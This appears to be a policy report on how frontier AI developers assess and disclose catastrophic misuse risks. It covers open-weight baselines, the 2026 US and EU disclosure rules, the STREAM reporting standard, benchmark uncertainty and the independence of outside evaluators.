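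Developers have already made a series of such comparisons. OpenAI measured gpt-oss against DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. Reflection measured Beam against a group that included gpt-oss-120b and Inkling, and it is now training a larger model, for which Beam can be part of the baseline. A developer that looks only at the risk the latest model adds can't tell whether the total risk has become unacceptable, and a single careless release raises the baseline for everyone. The comparisons so far don't show that the total risk has reached that point.

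### Fixed limits and the benefits of openness

A developer might reasonably defend releasing its own model by saying that withholding it would not stop the series, because somebody else will publish a similar one. But every company in the series can say the same, so the argument does not justify the series as a whole. Stopping the series would take joint action or government restrictions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that government bodies recognise limits on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for imposing them.

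Supporters of open models also argue that the benefits justify some added risk. Open weights let outsiders inspect a model, adapt it to their own work and depend less on a few large companies. They also help safety research. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is because they could study open weights, and that OpenAI's open models became the basis for safety filters that others can use. These benefits are substantial and count against a general ban on open models, but they do not show at what level of ability the danger would outweigh them. The next model in a series may also offer only slightly more benefit than the last, just as it adds only slightly more risk.

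A fixed baseline addresses the objection more directly. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before comparing models, and Wallace and colleagues urge developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. OpenAI considered both kinds of risk for gpt-oss, since its High threshold uses the tools of 2021 as a baseline, but Reflection's Limited rating has no fixed baseline.

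A fixed limit is most useful before any developer exceeds it, so it needs to apply to many developers. If E is already public, withholding F protects people only from the two points it adds, though the limit would still stop developers who respect it from pushing the series further.

Another proposal matches the amount of testing to the model's ability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below. This is a sensible use of limited testing resources, but the proposal also needs a fixed ability threshold because the best closed models keep improving, and a model well below the frontier in 2026 could exceed every model that existed in 2024.

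Developers can also delay publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety. Thinking Machines suggests starting with monitored access for a limited group, then widening it, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. During the earlier stages, the developer can still watch for misuse, withdraw access and give defenders time to prepare. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence a model should need to move to the next stage. If a developer judged each stage only against existing open models, the problem of the moving baseline would return.

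## What developers must disclose and what outsiders can check

Reflection's test report on Beam is dated the month after the model's release. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk tests by the day they release a model. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union collects reports that the public doesn't see. These rules mostly govern whether and when a developer reports, and leave the quality of the tests and most of the detail in the report to the company.

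### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Developers covered | Reporting on catastrophic risk | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Public summary of risk assessments and results, by the release date | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
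| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published risk documents, filed disclosures and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations | Confidential model report to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Code published in July 2025; power to fine from August 2026 |
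| US voluntary framework | Companies that choose to take part | Not public | None published | Finalised in August 2026 |

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can report these in a system card. The law sets no minimum standard for the tests, so a company could comply by honestly summarising a weak test. It bans materially false or misleading statements, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

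The most important clause is probably the one that penalises a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. This makes a voluntary policy binding. The company still writes the policy and can change it, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A rewording like Anthropic's revision of its CB-2 threshold would need a public explanation if it counted as material.

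The law covers only part of the harm that developers test for. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A shooting or bombing planned with a chatbot's advice therefore falls outside the definition, regardless of the death toll, and the law does not require companies to disclose their tests for that kind of help.

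SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer therefore can't exclude a risk by arguing that a rival's model already gives the same answers. This avoids the moving baseline that weakens comparisons between open models.

The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalty clause names only large developers. Smaller ones must publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, but don't have to publish test results. SB 53 would have required Reflection to publish Beam's risk results at release only if Beam had passed the computing threshold and Reflection, with its affiliates, had taken in more than $500 million the year before.

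**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act close to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Polk lists the main duties as filing disclosures, publishing detailed risk documents and reporting safety incidents.

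New York's rules could still become more demanding than California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to write rules. The department may be able to specify what a useful risk report contains, which SB 53 doesn't do.

The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, which binds the company whether or not it signs. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards, and on their reasons for releasing the model. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are one of four risks that every signatory must assess. When the code came out, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

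AI Office officials can see dangerous details in confidential reports and ask follow-up questions, so they may get better evidence than any reader of a system card. The public mostly has to trust that they used it well. The possible fines are also much larger than those in the American laws. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to 3% of that, or €300 million.

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for the federal government to test leading models before release. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a way to test hacking abilities, so it may not cover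 biology. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. The government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, in The Information, reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit. There may be good reasons to hide the test questions, but it is much harder to see why the list of risks the framework covers should be secret, since an attacker could do almost nothing with it.

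### What a reader needs to judge a result

STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is the closest thing the public has to a checklist for assessing a single test result. No law in the table provides one. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

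STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a useless test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The first version was written for question sets and is not sufficient for red-teaming or human trials.

Seven disclosures matter most for checking a test result. The table applies them to a recent one, GPT-6.2 Astra's score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, as SecureBio's summary of pre-release testing reports it.

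| Item | Why it matters | In the summary's account of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The released model may differ from the tested one | Present: an early pre-release version |
| Safeguards active | Refusals and filters can hide ability | Present: filters off, refused answers left out |
| Sample | A few questions give an unreliable score | Partly: the full set with images, run at least ten times, but no number of questions |
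| Baseline | A score means little without a human comparison | Partly: 21.6% for experts, but no number of experts |
| Grader | A poor grader can raise or lower every score | Missing |
| Threshold | Readers need to know what score would cause concern | Missing |
| Uncertainty | A small change may be noise | Missing: no margin of error |

SecureBio gives its methods and limitations in a separate technical report, so an item missing from the summary may well be public. STREAM would still mark it as missing, because it counts only what is in the document being assessed. That seems strict, but many people will read only the summary, and to find the number of questions (322) or OpenAI's threshold (31%) they would have to know where else to look.

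The missing margin of error matters most. If the 322 questions are a random sample of virology problems, a score of 61% has a margin of about five percentage points either way. Running the test ten times averages out variation in the model's answers but doesn't add questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of about three points over GPT-6 Astra is therefore weak evidence of progress, even after accounting for both models taking the same test. Its lead of almost 40 points over the experts is not in doubt.

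The format of a test can matter as much as its size. OpenAI's 2025 card for o3 used an easier version of the virology test, with one correct choice per question. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, so a reader of the card would have concluded that virology ability had stopped improving. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that when SecureBio used its harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%.

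### How developers compare

The same comparison checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. For their best-documented tests, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. None included an example question, fully described how the testers prompted the model, or said what evidence would overturn the company's conclusions.

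Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, in a chart where each model does a little better than the last. When the reviewers added human scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. This comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, but it is more worrying than the comparison with earlier models.

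These three reports were among the most detailed of their time. Other companies had either published no report on their flagship models or included too little about chemistry and biology to compare.

Some developers have released models before publishing a report on them, or without publishing one. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first card for the model in April. xAI released Grok 4 that July and its card in August. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. SB 53 now addresses much of this by requiring covered developers to publish by the release date. Whether a model is covered depends on the amount of computing used to train it, so a company can no longer exempt a model just by describing it as less than frontier.

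Human trials were rarer still. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed one for Anthropic but none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. It missed OpenAI's GPT-4 study and a Meta trial, reported in the company's 2024 paper on Llama 3, in which pairs of people planned fictitious attacks with or without the model.

Amazon and Reflection have since run their own trials, but the practice has not spread steadily. In their September 2026 cards, Anthropic and OpenAI relied mostly on substitutes for such trials.

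Outsiders supply much of the useful evidence about several other developers' models. SecureBio tracks how often Gemini and Grok refuse risky biology requests, and the US government has tested refusals in GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Reflection ran biology question sets on 12 rival open models. Anyone can run such tests on a publicly available model without the developer's help. But outsiders can't get a helpful-only version of a closed model unless the company provides one, so they learn more about what the product will say than about what the model can do. Open weights remove that obstacle, so the leading Chinese models, which have them, are easier to test than most American ones.

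### What should stay secret

Developers often have good reason to withhold findings, rubrics and test questions, because these could help an attacker or end up in a later model's training data. Critics reply that a claim nobody can check deserves little trust, particularly when the company making it wants to sell the product. Brundage (2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer goods, company accounts or food. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests and that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. These cases aren't evidence that an AI developer has done anything similar, but they show that a technical-looking safety report can mislead for a long time if outsiders can't see the data.

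Much of this dispute can be resolved by separating the details that would help an attacker from the rest. The number of participants, the margin of error, the maximum score and whether graders knew who had used the model are of no use to an attacker, so the case for secrecy doesn't apply to them. Anthropic left several of these out when it reported its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4. McCaslin and colleagues show that a developer can print a sample question with the pathogen and procedure blacked out and still let readers see how long and difficult the task is. In a post summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly favours as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, while holding back sensitive material such as CBRN datasets.

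Some conclusions depend on facts that should stay private, such as what an expert got the model to explain. For these, STREAM lets a developer show the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The statement is much more useful if the body gives its opinion on whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, rather than only confirming that it has seen the evidence.

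### How independent the evaluators are

Outside testing works only if the tester has enough time, enough access and little to lose by reporting bad results. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra was a fairly good example. It chose its own methods, and OpenAI gave it a version without biological safeguards. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access and delivering its final report, which was long enough to discover that the early version had lost its refusals but far too short for a human trial like Active Site's. It had the repaired version for only a week before the final report was due.

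Who pays for outside assessments and who chooses the assessors are harder problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. That is close to true of unreleased and helpful-only models, but overstated for public products, which outsiders have also tested. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when they are appropriate.

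AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. For example, the developer can't control the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. SecureBio reviewed its GPT-6.2 assessment against the standard, and METR has also adopted it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found large gaps in the roughly 19-page standard. The checklist covers staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, but not those who have just left or have a job offer.

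One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. The checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's link for this leads to the assessment's own disclosures, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist required. The checklist still has a gap, which would be easy to close. Scientific journals routinely ask for disclosures covering the past few years, and PNAS asks about the previous 48 months.

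AEF-1 can't remove the harder conflict of interest, as Bak-Coleman also argues. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get early access to the next model. Even without a threat, an organisation whose work depends on that access has a reason to be tactful. Being paid by the developer doesn't in itself disqualify an evaluator, since companies pay their financial auditors too. But a listed company can't go without an audit because it dislikes the auditor's opinion, while an AI developer can often release a model with no outside assessment.

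More than 100 researchers and evaluators signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which proposes that evaluators working inside companies get the same access as senior staff who do similar work, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues even if their findings are unflattering. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time and for specified reasons, such as public safety. These terms are sensible, although some signatories work for organisations that would get more business under them. The access condition would help most with mass-casualty tests, because it would let an outsider read the expert reviews that system cards summarise in one sentence.

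*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. In December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of its subsidiary xAI, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The value of the audits will depend on what the companies hire the auditors to do. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy would approve a model that passed a badly designed test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) emphasises that designing a good test is difficult for outsiders too.

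Government testers don't need a developer's money and can see classified material, which makes them the natural choice for testing nuclear risks. But they face other pressures. Staff at the US testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally reporting to a White House office in the autumn of 2026, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In Europe, the AI Office has held a workshop on what should qualify an outside evaluator as competent and independent, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Federation of American Scientists instead proposes a separate clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to models, developers could no longer drop them for publishing unfavourable results.
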